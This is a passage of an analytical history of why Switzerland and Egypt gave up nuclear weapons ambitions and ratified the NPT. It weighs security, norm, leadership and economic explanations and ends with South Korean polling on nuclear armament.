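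Swiss interest in nuclear weapons grew in the mid-1950s. Cerutti's *Neutralité et sécurité* uses government records to follow the debate among ministers. In 1955 the finance minister, Hans Streuli, told colleagues that tactical nuclear weapons would make Swiss defence much stronger. A commission of officers and officials agreed in 1957 that the army needed them, because without them Switzerland would be a military vacuum that might invite an attack from the east. Rudolf Bindschedler, the foreign ministry's chief lawyer, added that a neutral state had a duty to acquire nuclear weapons if it had no other effective way to defend its territory.

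In May 1958 the Social Democratic politician Fritz Giovanoli founded a committee to ban nuclear weapons from Switzerland. The justice minister, Markus Feldmann, who thought the campaign had communist links, pressed the Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member government, to answer it in public. On 11 July, before discussing the commission's report, the council declared that the army must have the most effective weapons to protect the country's independence and neutrality, and that these included nuclear weapons.

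The ministers had ordered only further study, but the *New York Times* reported that the Swiss would seek nuclear weapons. Anastas Mikoyan, a senior Soviet leader, told the Swiss ambassador that this was the end of Swiss neutrality.

### What the voters refused

France tested its first bomb in February 1960. The next month Paul Chaudet, now defence minister, proposed asking the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union whether they would sell Switzerland nuclear weapons on commercial terms. He also wanted to offer France money for its tests and Sweden money for joint research. The foreign minister, Max Petitpierre, replied that Switzerland would look ridiculous, and that the Soviet Union might be the only one to agree, to embarrass the Swiss.

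Petitpierre also warned that voters would accuse the government of trying to pre-empt their vote. In 1959 opponents of the bomb had submitted two popular initiatives, proposals to amend the constitution that go to a national vote if enough citizens sign them. In April 1960 the Federal Council refused Chaudet's request and ruled that any approach to a foreign government would need its new permission. Voters later rejected both initiatives, but while they were pending Petitpierre could cite them as another reason to block a purchase.

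Only men could vote. The totals come from *Historical Outline on the Question of Swiss Nuclear Armament* (Stussi-Lauterburg, 1996), a study by a government historian.

| Date | Proposal | For | Against | Cantons in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April 1962 | Ban nuclear weapons from Switzerland | 286,895 (34.8%) | 537,138 (65.2%) | Geneva, Neuchâtel, Ticino, Vaud |
| 26 May 1963 | Require a popular vote before the army could acquire them | 274,061 (37.8%) | 451,238 (62.2%) | The same four and Basel-Stadt |

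Voters could reject a ban on nuclear weapons without wanting Switzerland to acquire them. Friedrich Wahlen, who became foreign minister in 1961, had said in 1946 that every atomic bomb on Swiss soil would be a magnet for surprise attacks, and campaigners for the ban reprinted the speech. Wahlen did not disown it, but he argued that weapons were still changing and that a constitutional ban would limit the country's options. Many voters may have thought the same. Before the second vote, the government argued that a decision on nuclear weapons might depend on secret information and should not be exposed to the passions of a referendum. The majority voted no, which left the choice to ministers and parliament.

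The Cuban missile crisis fell between the two votes. Support for restricting the bomb was slightly higher after it than before, though the second proposal was also milder.

Cerutti thinks the results practically obliged the government to keep the option open. In November 1963 three experts reported that Switzerland could probably afford to make its own weapons. They estimated 720 million francs over 35 years for bombs using enriched uranium, or 2.1 billion over 27 years for plutonium. The harder problems were a shortage of specialists and a lack of space for tests. Military planners had in mind a first stock of 50 bombs, which the air force's new Mirage jets would carry.

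### The Mirage affair

In 1961 parliament had voted 828 million francs for 100 of these French jets. On 24 April 1964 the government asked for 576 million more, an increase of 70 per cent. A parliamentary inquiry found that the government had misled parliament. Parliament cut the order to 57 aircraft and demanded a reorganisation of the defence ministry. The chief of the general staff, Jakob Annasohn, and the air force commander, Etienne Primault, lost their posts, and Chaudet resigned in 1966. All three had supported the nuclear option, and Primault had once suggested that a plane like the Mirage could carry atomic bombs to Moscow.

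Stussi-Lauterburg found clear evidence in the files of the scandal's effect on the nuclear plans. On the same day as the request for more Mirage money, Annasohn asked for 20 million francs over three years to look for uranium in Switzerland, work on centrifuges and study weapons technology. In June the government agreed to pay for one expert.

Ministers had already been hesitant. At a meeting in November 1963 Willy Spühler, the energy minister, called a Swiss strategic deterrent nonsense and said it might attract a nuclear attack. The government responded to the experts' report only by asking for more studies. The scandal probably turned this hesitation into a refusal to pay. Parliament and the public were angry about the cost of aircraft and about being misled, and that anger could hurt the nuclear plans even if they did not object to nuclear weapons.

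Benno Zogg's chapter in Lottaz and Iwama adds a military reason. Swiss officers disagreed about whether to fight a mobile war, with counter-attacks that might cross the border, or to hold Swiss ground against an invader. Nuclear weapons and a strong air force were part of the plan for mobile war. After the Mirage affair removed some of that plan's main advocates, the government's 1966 defence concept gave priority to conventional defence of Swiss territory, where an army fighting among its own towns would have little use for tactical nuclear weapons.

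### Cheaper reactors and scarcer uranium

Chaudet had acknowledged in 1956 that any Swiss military use of atomic energy would depend on progress in the civilian industry. As in Sweden, that industry began with heavy-water reactors and then abandoned them. The state paid half the budget of a national group of companies that was building a Swiss-designed reactor at Lucens. In 1964 several large electricity companies left the project because American light-water reactors were cheaper. Zogg mentions no foreign threat behind their decision. By 1966 the government considered a purely Swiss reactor infeasible.

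The Lucens reactor started up in 1968, and its core partly melted the following year. One cause was corrosion of its metallic uranium fuel, which the designers had chosen partly for military reasons. The accident ended the Swiss design, but it came five years after the electricity companies had begun to leave, so it cannot explain why policy changed.

Foreign suppliers were also becoming more demanding. In 1965 Switzerland lost a uranium contract with Canada, and France broke off talks about another. Both deals failed over demands that the government declare the uranium would be used only for civilian purposes. The superpowers then hinted that countries outside the NPT might find it harder to buy uranium and power stations. This was a serious threat to a company that had chosen American reactors and would need enriched fuel for decades.

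### How the treaty's supporters won

Spühler became foreign minister in 1966. He thought the NPT would help improve relations between the superpowers, and his officials feared that Switzerland would be isolated if it refused to sign. The energy ministry and private companies supported him because they were worried about fuel. A government study in 1967 concluded that the treaty would not restrict any branch of the Swiss economy.

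The defence ministry had opposed them, but its new minister, Nello Celio, did not want a bomb. In 1967 he was surprised to learn that the government had authorised his ministry a year earlier to study centrifuges and fast breeder reactors. He told his colleagues that such work clearly pointed to a wish to develop atomic bombs, and that he wanted the ministry to have nothing to do with it. His own planners proposed a working group that would grow from 15 to 52 full-time staff, and in 1968 they calculated the cost of 400 warheads, but Celio allowed only two or three people to work on the question full-time.

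In July 1968 Celio moved to the finance ministry, which then refused to budget 1.5 million francs for centrifuges. Solingen would expect a finance ministry to oppose a nuclear programme, but the minister's own views seem to have mattered more than which ministry he ran. Celio had already opposed the programme as defence minister, and in 1955 an earlier finance minister, Streuli, had encouraged the army to consider the bomb.

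Spühler proposed signing the treaty on 20 August 1968. Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia that night, and the government postponed the decision. In October 1969 Britain's foreign secretary named Switzerland among six European countries that had not signed, and promised to keep trying to persuade them (Hansard 1969). Switzerland signed on 27 November. Some accounts give 17 November, but Diplomatische Dokumente der Schweiz (2012) confirms the later date from the government's minutes.

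West Germany signed the next day, probably not by coincidence. In June a senior trade official, Albert Weitnauer, had advised the economics minister that a West German signature should lead to a Swiss one. Switzerland had said it would join only if nearly everyone else did, and Weitnauer wrote that in practice this meant West Germany above all. The security explanation fits well here, since giving up the option was safer if a much larger neighbour did the same.

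### What neutrality was thought to require

Zogg emphasises money, technology and rivalry between ministries. Another explanation is that the Swiss changed their minds about what neutrality meant. In 1958 Bindschedler argued that a neutral country might have a duty to acquire nuclear weapons, and opponents of the 1962 initiative also campaigned on neutrality. In May 1969 Spühler told a parliamentary committee that the Swedes considered signing the NPT a neutral country's duty.

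The change was already under way in 1963, when the government debated the treaty banning all but underground nuclear tests. Chaudet objected that signing would align Switzerland with three powers against France and China. Wahlen replied that the treaty was compatible with neutrality and that strong humanitarian arguments supported it. The government sided with Wahlen but announced that it remained free to acquire nuclear weapons.

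Weitnauer's memo is the most interesting evidence for this explanation. He argued first that Swiss neutrality, although armed, had nothing "warlike" about it, and he considered this decisive. He did not mention exports or fuel, which a trade official might have been expected to raise. Bindschedler still opposed signing, partly because the treaty discriminated between states with the bomb and states without it.

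Both sides appealed to neutrality throughout, so it could not settle the argument alone. Ministers may also have reinterpreted it to suit a policy they already preferred for other reasons. The new understanding of neutrality helps to explain why signing seemed respectable in 1969, but it is a weaker explanation of why funding stopped in 1964, when the government was still defending its right to a bomb.

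### Seven years to ratify

The argument continued after Switzerland signed the treaty. The government did not ask parliament to approve ratification until 1974, and opponents, especially in the upper house, delayed it further. Meanwhile, the main nuclear exporters had begun to coordinate their rules in a group called the London Club, and treaty members received better terms.

The foreign minister, Pierre Graber, explained the consequences of not ratifying to a parliamentary committee in November 1976, in a speech published as Graber (2022), *Kernwaffenvertrag*. Canada was refusing to give Switzerland its most favourable terms until it ratified. The United States had announced that it would renegotiate all its nuclear cooperation agreements, and Graber expected it to set the same condition. No other country could replace Switzerland's usual suppliers within ten years. Swiss nuclear companies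 would also be at a disadvantage against foreign competitors, because their suppliers and customers would face restrictions on dealing with them. Graber even warned of sanctions outside the nuclear industry, citing a recent statement by President Ford.

Parliament gave final approval that December, and Switzerland ratified the treaty on 9 March 1977. Graber was trying to win a vote, so he had reason to make the danger sound serious. But the Canadian refusal was real, and he was openly describing pressure that governments usually prefer to hide.

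Some of this fits Solingen's theory, since companies that depended on foreign technology wanted the treaty and helped the ministries that supported it. But Switzerland already had an open, trading economy in 1958, when its government declared its support for nuclear weapons, so the country's economic outlook cannot explain the change. Industry did not always favour restraint either. Rudolf Sontheim, director of the industrial consortium Reaktor AG, argued in 1963 for reactors built solely to produce material for weapons.

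The price of American reactors changed first, and then the conditions attached to foreign fuel. If suppliers had set no conditions, the electricity companies would probably still have bought light-water reactors, and a Swiss bomb would still have lost much of its civilian support. But the companies would have had little reason to care whether Switzerland joined the NPT. Ratification therefore looks mainly like the result of supplier pressure working through Swiss firms. These firms were also a narrow group. The case for the treaty rested on reactors and uranium, and there is little sign of the banks and general exporters central to Solingen's outward-looking coalition.

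Public opposition mattered less in Switzerland than in Sweden. Swiss campaigners made it harder for the government to approach foreign sellers in 1960, but they never won a majority. Restraint did not require one, because even though voters had refused to ban the bomb, nobody could force parliament to fund it or electricity companies to build the reactors it needed.

### The last committee

In April 1969, seven months before Switzerland signed the treaty, the defence ministry set up a committee to preserve enough knowledge to build a bomb if circumstances changed completely. Stussi-Lauterburg gives the example of West Germany acquiring nuclear weapons after the treaty had collapsed. The committee met 27 times in almost twenty years, and from 1970 to 1972 it spent less than 68,000 francs in total. The Swiss National Museum describes this as a secret weapons programme that continued until 1988,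 which makes it sound more substantial than it was.

The committee's members discussed several times how Switzerland might buy and store natural uranium. According to Stussi-Lauterburg, nobody pointed out that the state already had about five and a half tonnes at a powder factory in Wimmis, although a popular magazine had reported this in 1958. The government placed the stock under international inspection in 1981. At the end of 1985 the committee's chairman asked the defence minister to have the government confirm that Switzerland still wanted to be able to build a bomb, and received little encouragement. The committee eventually voted to dissolve itself, with one abstention, and the defence minister, Arnold Koller, agreed on 1 November 1988.

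## Egypt: why Sadat ratified the treaty in 1981

Egypt renounced nuclear weapons in two decisions. It gave up trying to get a bomb some time between its defeat by Israel in June 1967 and the mid-1970s, and it ratified the NPT in February 1981, under President Anwar Sadat. Egypt had less chance of making a bomb than Sweden or Switzerland because it was much poorer, but it had a more obvious reason to want one because it had fought several wars with a neighbour that was building a nuclear arsenal.

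Few Egyptian documents on either decision are open to researchers. The fullest history, Walsh's *Bombs Unbuilt* (2001), is based on interviews with Egyptian officials in the 1990s and on American and British archives.

### What Nasser tried

Egypt's first reactor, a small Soviet research model, started up at Inshas, near Cairo, in 1961. It made too little plutonium for a weapon. Ibrahim Hilmy Abdel Rahman, an early head of the atomic energy agency, had also asked the Soviet Union for a reprocessing laboratory, partly because it would give Egypt the option of a bomb. The Soviets replied that Egypt was not technically ready.

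President Gamal Abdel Nasser took more interest after 21 December 1960, when Israel's prime minister, David Ben-Gurion, confirmed that his country was building a reactor at Dimona. Two days later Nasser said that if Israel made a bomb, Egypt would get one too, "at any price". He put Salah Hedayat, a former ordnance officer who hoped to match Israel's nuclear capability, in charge of all the institutions doing nuclear work. Nasser also began asking other governments for help.

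| When | Whom Egypt asked | What it wanted | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1961 | Arab League | A joint nuclear programme in Egypt, paid for by other members | Little interest, especially from the monarchies |
| Before 1962 | India | Probably help with reprocessing | India could not pass on sensitive technology because it depended on Canadian aid |
| About 1963 | Soviet Union | A reactor, and talks about weapons | No weapons |
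| December 1963 | China | Weapons technology | No country would share it, and the bomb was costly and of limited use |
| 1965 | China | A reprocessing laboratory | A promise, but little help |
| After June 1967 | China | Weapons technology | Egypt should rely on itself |

Most of this comes from interviews some thirty years later, and much of it from one journalist, Mohamed Heikal, who was close to Nasser. Several other officials confirmed that Nasser discussed weapons with the Soviet Union and China. The last request is doubtful, because Kamal Effat, one of the three Egyptians who made the trip, denied that they talked about weapons. Heikal also recalled Nasser telling the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that he did not think he would build a bomb because he expected Israel to use its own only if Egypt attacked.

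At home, Hedayat's agency wanted a power reactor that ran on natural uranium. Such a reactor, together with a reprocessing plant, would have been Egypt's most direct route to a weapon. West Germany made a proposal early in 1961 and was still waiting for a reply that July. Egypt did not invite bids until September 1964, when it sought a plant of at least 150 megawatts at Borg El Arab, near Alexandria. Siemens offered a heavy-water reactor with a fuel factory, but Egypt chose a light-water reactor from Westinghouse, which Egyptian officials thought was the better deal financially. The United States refused Egypt's 1966 request for a $100 million loan to buy the plant.

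Gregory (1995) explains the choice differently in *Egypt's Nuclear Program*, writing that Egypt had agreed to buy the Siemens reactor but cancelled when it broke off relations with West Germany over the supply of tanks to Israel. Walsh doubts this because Egypt was still negotiating with the Germans almost a month after the break. Either way, money or a diplomatic quarrel decided which reactor Egypt would buy, and a government determined to build a bomb would probably not have allowed that.

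Hedayat lost his ministry in March 1964 after a dispute with a rising rival in the government. Some of his scientists, who resented his military manner and lack of an advanced degree, complained in writing to his superiors. In 1965 his main opponent in the agency replaced him. By then Nasser had as much as a third of the Egyptian army fighting in Yemen's civil war, and the country was running short of foreign currency.

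According to *Egypt's Nuclear Deal with Russia*, from the Israeli BESA Center, Hedayat said in a 1995 interview that Egypt had run a military nuclear programme from the early 1960s until Nasser's death in 1970. Walsh, who also interviewed Hedayat that year, found that many of the agency's staff wanted to match Israel but that its official work did not include a bomb. A separate military group studied radiological weapons, which scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, and perhaps nuclear weapons too. But *Egypt Nuclear Overview*, from the Washington nonproliferation organisation NTI, notes that Nasser never gave nuclear weapons a separate budget. Egypt also never obtained a reprocessing or enrichment plant. This mixed evidence probably explains why the statistical data sets disagree about Egypt.

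Security concerns explain Nasser's interest in a bomb, which grew with the news from Dimona, better than they explain his lack of effort to get one. In *Missing the mark*, Elbahtimy (2018) found that concern about Dimona played only a marginal role in Egyptian decisions before the 1967 war. Egypt had no deliberate plan to destroy the reactor and entered the war through miscalculation. Its leaders seem to have feared an Israeli bomb without treating it as their most urgent problem. Nasser is also a difficult case for Hymans's theory, which predicts that a leader with so much apparent fear and pride would quickly decide to seek a bomb. However, only scoring his speeches could show whether he was that type of leader.

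### Defeat in 1967 and a signature in 1968

Egypt lost the Sinai peninsula with its oil wells, the income from the Suez Canal and much of its foreign aid as a result of the June 1967 war. The government froze the atomic agency's funds and shelved the Westinghouse plant. General Hasan al-Badri, one of Nasser's military advisers, said that Nasser still wanted a bomb but concluded that Egypt could build one only "if the national budget is cut in half". Walsh could not find anyone who had attended the meeting with scientists at which Nasser supposedly discussed this, but the story is plausible because Egypt was already greatly increasing its military spending to replace the weapons it had lost.

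Egypt signed the NPT on 1 July 1968, the day it opened for signature, but refused to ratify it until Israel joined. Egypt gave up little by signing, since it could not afford the nuclear plants the treaty would have restricted. Waiting for Israel also gave Egyptian diplomats an argument they could use at every international meeting.

Sadat became president in 1970. By the time he attacked Israeli forces in October 1973, his officers assumed that Israel had nuclear weapons and planned accordingly. Ahmed Fakhr, an Egyptian whom Walsh interviewed, said that Sadat never asked the armed forces to study a nuclear option of their own. Walsh therefore dates Egypt's turn away from the bomb to the 1973 war.

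In *Egypt*, a chapter written soon after Sadat's death in 1981, Selim is less sure that interest in nuclear weapons had gone. In 1975, after Israel hinted that it might use a nuclear bomb in a future war, Sadat set up a council for atomic energy under his own chairmanship and told officials to speed up the power programme. Selim infers that the government saw the programme as a possible route to weapons. But in its talks with the United States, Egypt had already agreed to international inspection of the reactors it hoped to buy, and to have their plutonium reprocessed and stored abroad. These terms would have made the power stations a poor source of material for a bomb.

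On either account, Egypt had stopped trying to get a bomb before it made peace with Israel or had much time to open its economy. Cost and the failure to find a supplier best explain why it stopped. Peace and the opening of the economy may explain why Egypt did not try again and why it ratified the treaty.

### The reactors Egypt could not buy

After the 1973 war, Western governments offered Egypt nuclear power stations to rebuild relations. In June 1974 President Nixon visited Cairo and announced plans to sell Egypt two 600-megawatt reactors for an estimated $1.2 billion. The two governments initialled an agreement in 1976. Before they could sign a final version, Congress passed a law in 1978 that required buyers of American reactors to open all their nuclear activities to inspection. Talks with Westinghouse on two power plants stopped in 1979 because Egypt refused to accept American inspectors,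 according to the Multinational Monitor's *Egypt Moves into Nuclear Arena* (1981).

Sadat's government also approached West Germany and France. French negotiators initialled a deal for a 1,000-megawatt reactor but hesitated to complete it, mainly because Egypt had not ratified the NPT. In February 1980 the United States declined to finance a reactor because State Department rules barred such loans to countries outside the treaty.

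By then Egypt's plans had grown to eight reactors, which would supply 40 per cent of its electricity by 2000. Officials expected electricity demand to rise so fast that meeting it with oil would use up all the oil Egypt produced. They estimated that the reactors would cost $12 billion to $15 billion and planned to set aside $500 million a year from oil profits. Critics, including scientists at Egyptian universities, disputed the forecasts and the cost, but the government had committed itself to the programme, which it could not start without foreign companies.

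The ministers of electricity and oil wrote a joint memorandum arguing that Egypt needed nuclear energy and therefore had to join the treaty. Over the previous few years, Sadat had given the electricity ministry control of the nuclear programme, first making it responsible for the American reactors and then, in 1978, placing the whole atomic energy agency under it. Hedayat, who ran the programme in the 1960s, had wanted to match Israel, but the ministry wanted to generate power, and staying outside the treaty was an obstacle to that. This fits Walsh's general conclusion, drawn from Egypt and Australia, that internal politics and institutions explain nuclear decisions better than threats, resources or norms do.

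### The argument in Cairo

Sadat asked a commission under Boutros Boutros-Ghali, a senior diplomat who later became UN secretary-general, to consider ratifying the treaty. Its members discussed whether Egypt could build nuclear weapons and whether it should. Many foreign ministry officials opposed the treaty because Israel had not joined it. In a paper submitted to the commission, the armed forces estimated that Israel had forty warheads.

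Other officials, reportedly including the defence minister, wanted to ratify because the treaty would bring technology that might later help Egypt counter Israel's arsenal. Ibrahim Nafie, editor of the newspaper *Al-Ahram*, wrote that ratification would strengthen Egypt's nuclear option, and that Egypt could leave the treaty if Israel became a credible threat. The foreign minister made the same point about leaving when the opposition Socialist Labor Party objected in parliament.

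Selim treats the hope of a future nuclear option as one of the government's main reasons for ratifying. Walsh thinks few officials had this hope and most supporters expected ratification to end Egypt's nuclear ambitions. The public statements are weak evidence for Selim's view, because a government defending an unpopular treaty had reason to assure critics that it was giving nothing up. Still, the statements show that the treaty's supporters did not think they could win by arguing that nuclear weapons were wrong.

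Sadat announced in December 1980 that Egypt would ratify the treaty. Egypt ratified it on 22 February 1981 and deposited the documents four days later. In the accompanying statement, included in the United Nations' *Letter dated 26 February 1981 from the Permanent Representative of Egypt* (1981), Egypt said it was about to build power reactors and felt "justified" in expecting help from industrial countries. It also criticised the superpowers for failing to disarm.

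Egypt gave another reason that April, in a letter published in the United Nations' *Establishment of a Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zone in the Region of the Middle East* (1981). The previous December, the General Assembly had for the first time called for such a zone without objection, and in the letter Egypt said it was "encouraged" by this. The vote may have made ratification easier to defend, and the foreign minister cited Israel's acceptance of the resolution when he spoke in parliament. But the vote did not prompt the government to reconsider, because the Boutros-Ghali commission had already been set up after the American refusal in February 1980.

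The order of events strongly supports the view that Egypt ratified the treaty to get reactors. Suppliers made ratification a condition of sale, Egypt held out for years while its projects stalled, and then the ministries that needed the equipment asked for the policy to change. It is harder to say whether this was an inducement or outside pressure, since refusing to sell a reactor without ratification is much the same as offering one in return for it. The same events could also support Gibbons's view that American influence led Egypt to join.

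### Sadat's opening to the West

Solingen attributes the change to Sadat's economic policy of *infitah*, or "opening". A 1974 law offered foreign investors tax holidays and protection against nationalisation. Sadat reopened the Suez Canal in 1975 and ended Egypt's friendship treaty with the Soviet Union in 1976. He wanted Western loans, investment and technology to revive an economy that Nasser had run largely through state companies.

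The timing only partly fits Solingen's argument. Nasser's government froze the nuclear programme and signed the NPT while its economic policy was still inward-looking. Solingen can reply that Egypt ratified the treaty only after the economic opening began. But ratification came seven years into the new policy and soon after a specific refusal of finance, and the refusal explains the date better.

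The opening was also limited. In January 1977 the government cut food subsidies to satisfy the IMF, but Sadat restored them after riots broke out. State companies continued to dominate industry. Selim notes that, despite the open-door policy, only government bodies planned, financed and managed the nuclear programme. Solingen expects outward-looking coalitions to distrust large, expensive state projects like this, and there is little sign that private exporters or banks asked for the treaty.

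Solingen's argument is more useful for explaining what Egypt now stood to lose. Sadat had made his government heavily dependent on American friendship. At the Camp David peace talks, Egyptian negotiators proposed that Israel promise not to use nuclear weapons against Egypt, that both countries ban such weapons, or that both accept full inspection. Israel rejected all three, but Egypt still signed the peace treaty with Israel in 1979. It got back Sinai and received large amounts of American aid, while most Arab governments cut off relations. Sadat's government would therefore have had a lot to lose by starting a new weapons programme.

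The peace also made another war less likely, as the security explanation requires, although it left Israel's arsenal intact. The lower risk of war made ratification safer, but it was not a reason to ratify, since Egypt could have had peace without ratifying the NPT. Fear of an Israeli attack on Egyptian reactors explains even less about the February 1981 vote, because Israel did not bomb Iraq's Osirak reactor until that June, after Egypt had ratified. The raid did worry Egyptians. The head of the bar association asked whether Egypt's eight planned reactors might be bombed too, and the electricity minister replied that concrete shields would protect them.

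Egypt's lack of expertise and money mattered throughout. Selim reports that the atomic energy agency's research budget in one year of the 1970s was less than $5 million, and that many of its scientists left for teaching posts in Egypt or other Arab countries. Experts at the state uranium company thought Egypt could mine only a tenth of the uranium its nuclear power plans required. Because Egypt depended so heavily on imports, it could not easily have built a bomb in secret, and it therefore gave up less by ratifying than Sweden had.

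### How much the norm explains

Some evidence supports Rublee's view that Egypt's leaders came to share other countries' disapproval of the bomb. Egypt helped negotiate the NPT in the 1960s and had promoted a Middle East free of nuclear weapons since 1974, well before ratification could bring it a reactor. Joining the treaty also let Egypt accept IAEA inspectors instead of American ones, which was easier to reconcile with national dignity.

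The main objection to the treaty in Cairo was that Israel had not joined, and the main arguments for it were electricity and the right to withdraw. Officials who no longer wanted a bomb would have needed those arguments less. Egypt's behaviour looks more like what Rublee calls social conformity, an effort to win approval, than like persuasion. Even that label is uncertain, because the approval came with the prospect of reactors and aid.

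### When the reactors did not come

Ratification at first seemed to work. France signed an agreement the same month for two 1,000-megawatt reactors, and agreements with the United States and West Germany followed by September. In 1983 Egypt invited bids for two reactors at El Dabaa, on the coast west of Alexandria, but then repeatedly postponed its decision.

Egyptian officials later blamed the suppliers' export controls. Gregory finds that the controls mattered much less after 1981 than money, weak political support and safety fears. The US Export-Import Bank refused to lend about $250 million because it doubted that Egypt would repay. The French company Framatome withdrew in 1986 when it could not get export credit guarantees. The Chernobyl accident that April increased the doubts, and Egypt cancelled the tender in 1987. Hosni Mubarak, Sadat's successor, said in 1992 that a few power stations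 could cost $18 billion to $20 billion and that he would leave "a debt for the citizens".

If Egypt had joined only to get reactors, it had good reason to reconsider by 1987, but it complained and stayed. Supporters of the inducement explanation can answer that companies had offered to sell the reactors and Egypt could not pay, so nobody had clearly broken the bargain. Leaving would also have ruined any chance of buying them later, and American aid of more than $1 billion a year continued. The missing reactors therefore refute the narrow claim that Egypt stayed in the treaty for reactors it expected soon, but not the broader claim that it stayed for the benefits of good relations with Washington.

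Egypt remained in the treaty while the peace held, as the security explanation predicts. Solingen would also expect this, because Mubarak's government still needed Western aid and credit. A norm that officials had really accepted would have kept Egypt in the treaty too. Egypt's continued membership therefore doesn't show which of the three explanations is right.

Decisions inside Egypt are more informative. In 1983 the atomic energy agency's board had to choose between two designs for a new research reactor. One committee recommended a light-water model and another a heavy-water model, the better source of plutonium. Senior government officials told the board not to discuss the heavy-water model. Egypt eventually bought a 22-megawatt light-water reactor from Argentina, which reached full power in 1998. The government had ruled out the design more useful for making a bomb when ratification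 had still not brought it a nuclear power station.

The armed forces may have been less committed to renunciation. Walsh collected reports that Abdel Halim Abu Ghazala, defence minister in the 1980s, encouraged work related to nuclear weapons, but warns that many of them depend on a single source or on people who were not directly involved. Mubarak said in 1998 that it made no sense for Egypt to have no nuclear, chemical or biological weapons while Israel did as it liked. He was speaking on the anniversary of the 1973 war and may have said it for effect, but the remark is hard to reconcile with the idea that Egypt's leaders no longer saw any use for such weapons.

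### Israel's arsenal and Egypt's own laboratories

Egypt turned its complaint about Israel into a long diplomatic campaign. In 1995, when NPT members met to decide on extending the treaty, Egypt threatened to block consensus on making it permanent. It dropped the threat in return for a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The 2010 review conference called for a meeting on such a zone in 2012. The organisers postponed it, and Egypt's delegation walked out of a treaty session in April 2013 in response. Egypt has also refused to accept the IAEA's Additional Protocol or join the convention against chemical weapons while Israel stays outside the NPT.

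The campaign suggests that Egypt regards its membership as its side of an unfinished bargain. Egypt has punished the other members by refusing further commitments rather than by withdrawing from the treaty it ratified in 1981. This is less damaging to Egypt than leaving would be, and it gives Egypt more influence, because only a member can threaten to obstruct the treaty's conferences.

In 2004 the IAEA found that Egypt had failed to report experiments between 1990 and 2003 in which scientists irradiated uranium, and had left imported uranium out of its first declaration. The agency's 2005 report added uranium conversion experiments, thorium irradiation and preparations for reprocessing. The treaty allowed all this work if Egypt declared it. Egypt blamed differing interpretations of its safeguards agreement and cooperated with the investigation. The agency found no policy of concealment but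 called the repeated failures "a matter of concern". In 2007 and 2008 it detected traces of highly enriched uranium at Inshas, which Egypt thought might have arrived on contaminated containers.

These experiments are weak evidence of a weapons plan, because they were small and some took place at laboratories that had worked openly for decades. They do show that Egypt's scientists kept some knowledge useful for a bomb, and that its government had been careless about its own declarations while demanding inspection of Israel.

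Egypt revived its plans for El Dabaa in 2006. In January 2012, protesters occupied and looted the site, saying the state had taken their land without proper compensation. After earlier attempts had failed over financing, Russia agreed to build the plant and lend most of the money. Construction of the first reactor began in 2022, forty-one years after ratification, and NTI's *Egypt* lists four power reactors under construction. They use light water, like the previous two reactors Egypt chose. Egypt still claims the right to enrich uranium and reprocess fuel, but has built no plant for either.

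## Does renunciation last when security worsens?

Egypt stayed in the NPT after its hopes of reactors faded, but peace with Israel had also made restraint safer. A harder test is a state whose enemies grow more dangerous or whose protector becomes less reliable. Its restraint should then weaken if it rested on an ally's protection, but last if it rested on conviction or trade. South Korea, Germany, Sweden and Switzerland have had reason to reconsider since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and Donald Trump returned to the US presidency in 2025.

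None of the four is known to have started a weapons programme, but a state can move towards the bomb in less obvious ways. A politician can easily raise the idea of a bomb, perhaps to win votes or to frighten an ally into firmer promises. A government can change its commitments, for example by giving the three months' notice that the NPT requires before a member withdraws. A technical step, such as building an enrichment plant, shortens the time needed to make a bomb whatever the government intends.

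### What would count as a defeat

Supporters of each explanation should say in advance which result they would accept as a defeat.

| Explanation | What would count as a defeat | The excuse to rule out beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| **Security and outside pressure** | A threatened state loses its protector, could build a bomb without being attacked, and still abstains for years | Some protection must have remained |
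| **Norm against acquiring the bomb** | A respected government openly builds a bomb and meets little protest at home or abroad | The norm exists, but one state broke it |
| **Leader's idea of the nation** | A leader whose earlier speeches show both fear and pride has full control of policy but never seeks a bomb | The speeches were misleading |
| **Outward-looking coalition** | A government that relies on exporters and banks builds a bomb although it expects heavy sanctions | The government had really turned inward |

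The security explanation is the hardest to disprove this way, because protection rarely ends on a particular day. The United States still has troops in South Korea and Germany, so supporters of the explanation can say that neither country has yet faced the real test. To make the explanation testable, they would need to name a threshold, such as the withdrawal of those troops.

### South Korea: voters for the bomb, a government against it

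Gallup Korea telephoned 1,001 adults on 25–27 August 2026 and found that 65 per cent wanted South Korea to have nuclear weapons and 30 per cent did not. Support was 78 per cent among conservative People Power Party voters and 60 per cent among governing Democratic Party voters, as 김 reported in *"우리나라도 핵무장 해야" 국민 65%가 찬성* (2026). In September a different survey also found majority support for a national bomb, according to ntv's *Weniger Südkoreaner sind für Vereinigung mit Nordkorea* (2026). Most people in that survey thought dialogue and compromise with the North Korean government were impossible.

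The August poll came at a bad time for the alliance. The annual exercise with US forces had ended the week before, after Trump ordered it sharply scaled back, as 詹 reported in *韓國民調： 65%支持擁核、近半認同李在明收回「這個」* (2026). But most South Koreans had favoured a bomb for years. Gallup Korea found 60 per cent support in September 2017, just after North Korea's largest nuclear test. A poll for the Chicago Council on Global Affairs found 71 per cent in December 2021, when Joe Biden was president and the alliance was in better condition. Weaker American protection therefore did not create the majority.

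Fear of a North Korean attack does not fully explain support for the bomb either. In the August poll, 70 per cent thought South Korea's armed forces were stronger than the North's, and only 39 per cent thought the North might start a war. At least 26 per cent of those polled therefore wanted the bomb without thinking the North might start a war. Some may worry about China or nuclear blackmail, but others probably want the bomb for national standing or independence, as Hughes suggested.

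These results are strong evidence that the South Korean public has not absorbed a norm against acquiring the bomb. A public that believed respectable states do without the bomb would not support acquiring it by two to one. The norm could still influence South Korean diplomats and ministers, but without much support from voters.

Gallup's question did not mention consequences, and polls that do have produced different results. In 2023 the Korea Institute for National Unification, a state-funded research body, found that about 60 per cent favoured a bomb. Support fell below 40 per cent when interviewers described possible consequences such as economic sanctions or the end of the US alliance. In the Chicago Council's poll, few supporters had changed their minds when asked about consequences. So wording affects the results a good deal, and neither poll can show how support would change if real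 sanctions affected people's jobs and savings.

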